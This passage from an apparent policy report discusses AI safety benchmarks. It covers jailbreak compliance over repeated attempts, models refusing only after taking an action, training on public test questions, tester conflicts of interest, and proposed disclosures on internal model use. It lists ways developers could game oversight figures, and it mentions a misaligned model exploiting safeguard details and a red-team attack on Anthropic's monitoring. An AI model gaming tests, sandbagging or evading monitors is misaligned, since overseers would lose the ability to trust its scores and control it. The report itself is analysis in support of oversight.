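The 2026 results suggest that newer tests measure more than general ability. If general ability explained the scores, models would rank in much the same order on every test, but Google's Gemini 4 models do well on prompt injection and worse than OpenAI's on cheating. The four models FAR.AI tested were all among the leading ones, yet their prices differed more than a hundredfold. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its general ability scores, so readers can check the relationship. Ability may still explain part of the improvement between generations, such as the fall in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

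A score also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. The rates for individual models ranged from 3.6 per cent to 44.2 per cent, with MiniMax's M3.1 Flash the highest. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3 per cent of the requests at least once in five tries.

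If the model's five runs had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵, or about 95 per cent. The model must therefore refuse some requests consistently and comply with others quite often. A single-attempt rate understates what a persistent attacker can get, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent overstates it. Rankings need to publish both the single-attempt rate and the measured rate over repeated attempts.

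Arena also found that in 29.5 per cent of cases a model refused only after taking an action. A test that checks only the final answer would count these cases as successes.

### Private questions and outside testers

The main defence against training on the test is to keep the questions secret, as Gray Swan does. Scale Labs uses both public and private questions in FORTRESS, a version of which is part of the Artificial Analysis index. Comparing results on the two sets can reveal such training. If a model refuses 98 per cent of the harmful public requests but only 85 per cent of equally hard private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set, intentionally or not.

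FORTRESS also reports a separate score for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page describes a test for the same problem that uses benign requests that sound sensitive. A customer can choose its own balance between caution and usefulness more easily with separate scores than with one combined number.

Even secret questions become too easy, so testers have to keep replacing them. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions. In its November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 per cent of which succeeded. Arena took its 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, which should make them harder for a model to recognise as a test.

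Esposito and Zhang argue that good test questions get more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write them, and that private testers will invest too little because most of the benefit goes to other people. They recommend public funding, secret questions and open procedures, so that outsiders can examine how a test works without seeing what is on it.

Secrecy means readers have to trust the tester, and many testers have ties to the companies they test. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, as Faisal notes. Transluce, a nonprofit tester, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees, 6 per cent from donations by OpenAI employees, and none from the companies themselves.

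Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard that requires outside evaluators to publish rules on conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is much too weak. He writes that it overlooks recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and cannot deal with a tester's fear of losing access after a critical report. Disclosure does not remove these pressures, but percentages like Transluce's at least let readers decide how far to discount a result, which a general assurance of independence would not.

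### Do companies act on what testers find?

Outside tests do little for safety if developers ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did after such tests. Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They judged 211 of these to be adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

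Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments did not do much better. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix and linked it to the finding. Companies have reasons not to publicise their weaknesses, so the study does not show that they ignored 86 per cent of the serious findings. Some companies do respond. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards, then used the weaknesses the testers found to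 strengthen them.

Still, outsiders cannot tell whether a company quietly repaired a problem or did nothing. It would help if companies disclosed a few fixed items: when they learned of a finding, what they changed and when, and whether the tester confirmed that the fix worked. Where details would help attackers, a company could publish only the dates and the confirmation. The Belfer Center study also recommends formal procedures for responding to and following up on findings, modelled on those in industries such as food, energy and finance.

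### Figures for internal use

Some indicators of company practice already exist. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the longest continuous access a developer gave any outside tester before release and the highest level of technical access. One entry lists continuous access of between two and three weeks.

Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller list for models that developers use internally. This category includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining key systems, even if customers can use it too. They reason that a model with access to the company's training code poses much the same danger whether or not it is on sale.

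They suggest 15 disclosures, about a model's capabilities, its use, its safeguards and the company's internal rules. Most call for prose, but several are figures or could easily become figures. Each has a weakness that a developer could exploit:

| Proposed figure | What it could reveal | How a developer could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Gaps in oversight | Approve changes after a quick glance |
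| Share of the computing power for running models internally that goes to models doing sensitive work | How fast AI is taking over research | Move heavy use outside the period measured |
| How long models work without human direction | How far a mistake could spread | Add brief check-ins that change nothing |
| Scores on tests of AI research and programming | Sudden jumps in ability | Make little effort to draw out the model's best work |
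| Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Whether safeguards match the danger | Train on the tests |
| Approximate number of employees with access | The risk from insiders | Leave out contractors |

Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging the figure for computing power over the month before publication, but reports might come out only every three months. Suppose total use stays constant and the share is 60 per cent in the first two months and 30 per cent in the third. The company would report 30 per cent, although the three-month average was 50 per cent. Averaging over all three months would solve this. The proposal also lets companies measure in computing operations, chip-hours or tokens, so two companies' figures might not be comparable.

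When companies cannot disclose everything, the paper gives priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards the internal models have
- what share of changes to the training process human experts review, and by what method

Only the last is a figure. It is a good choice because an error or sabotage in the training process could carry over into later models. But like other process indicators, it doesn't measure how careful the work was.

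Suppose ten reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, together check 1,000 changes a week, or one every 24 minutes per reviewer. If AI agents then produce 10,000 changes a week and the same staff review them all, the company can still report that 100 per cent of changes were reviewed, although reviewers now have only 2.4 minutes for each. Also reporting the median review time would reveal the drop. Better still, the company could plant faults in some changes and report how many the reviewers caught, though staff might review more carefully if they knew which weeks contained planted faults.

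Charnock and colleagues mention that a later version could count the defects that reviewers find. They think such data might belong in private reports to regulators because it could reveal gaps in oversight. A low defect count, like a low incident count, could result from not looking hard.

### Who should receive the figures, and when

The paper recommends a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, so a similar schedule would add less work. A fixed date is also easy to enforce, but the requirement to report significant changes is easier to avoid, because the developer decides what counts as significant and could split one large change into several small ones.

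Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card because internal research continues between releases. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted testers would get the sensitive details. Limiting the public version would protect information about safeguards that attackers, or a misaligned model, could use. It would also avoid showing competitors how much computing power a company devotes to automating research, which might encourage them to speed up their own.

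The confidential version might be more candid, but only its recipients, such as regulators, could compare companies properly. If one company published a rounded figure and another published only the word "most", customers could not tell how the two differed. The public summary would therefore need a few compulsory figures of its own.

The paper accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but it argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use their published frameworks against them. That seems optimistic, because a written record deters false claims only if someone can compare it with what happened inside the company. The paper also warns that a developer may avoid examining its own practices closely if it would have to publish what it found.

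Outside access helps with both. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. As with the missing filters, Anthropic could not have reported weaknesses it did not know about.

Dates would be among the easiest internal figures to check. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before using it widely inside the company. Every developer could report the time between the end of such tests and the start of wide internal use, with a negative number if wide use began before the tests ended. Regulators could then compare these figures with access logs. They would first have to define when wide use begins, perhaps as the day the fiftieth person or agent gets access. Otherwise, a developer could call the first few months a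 pilot.
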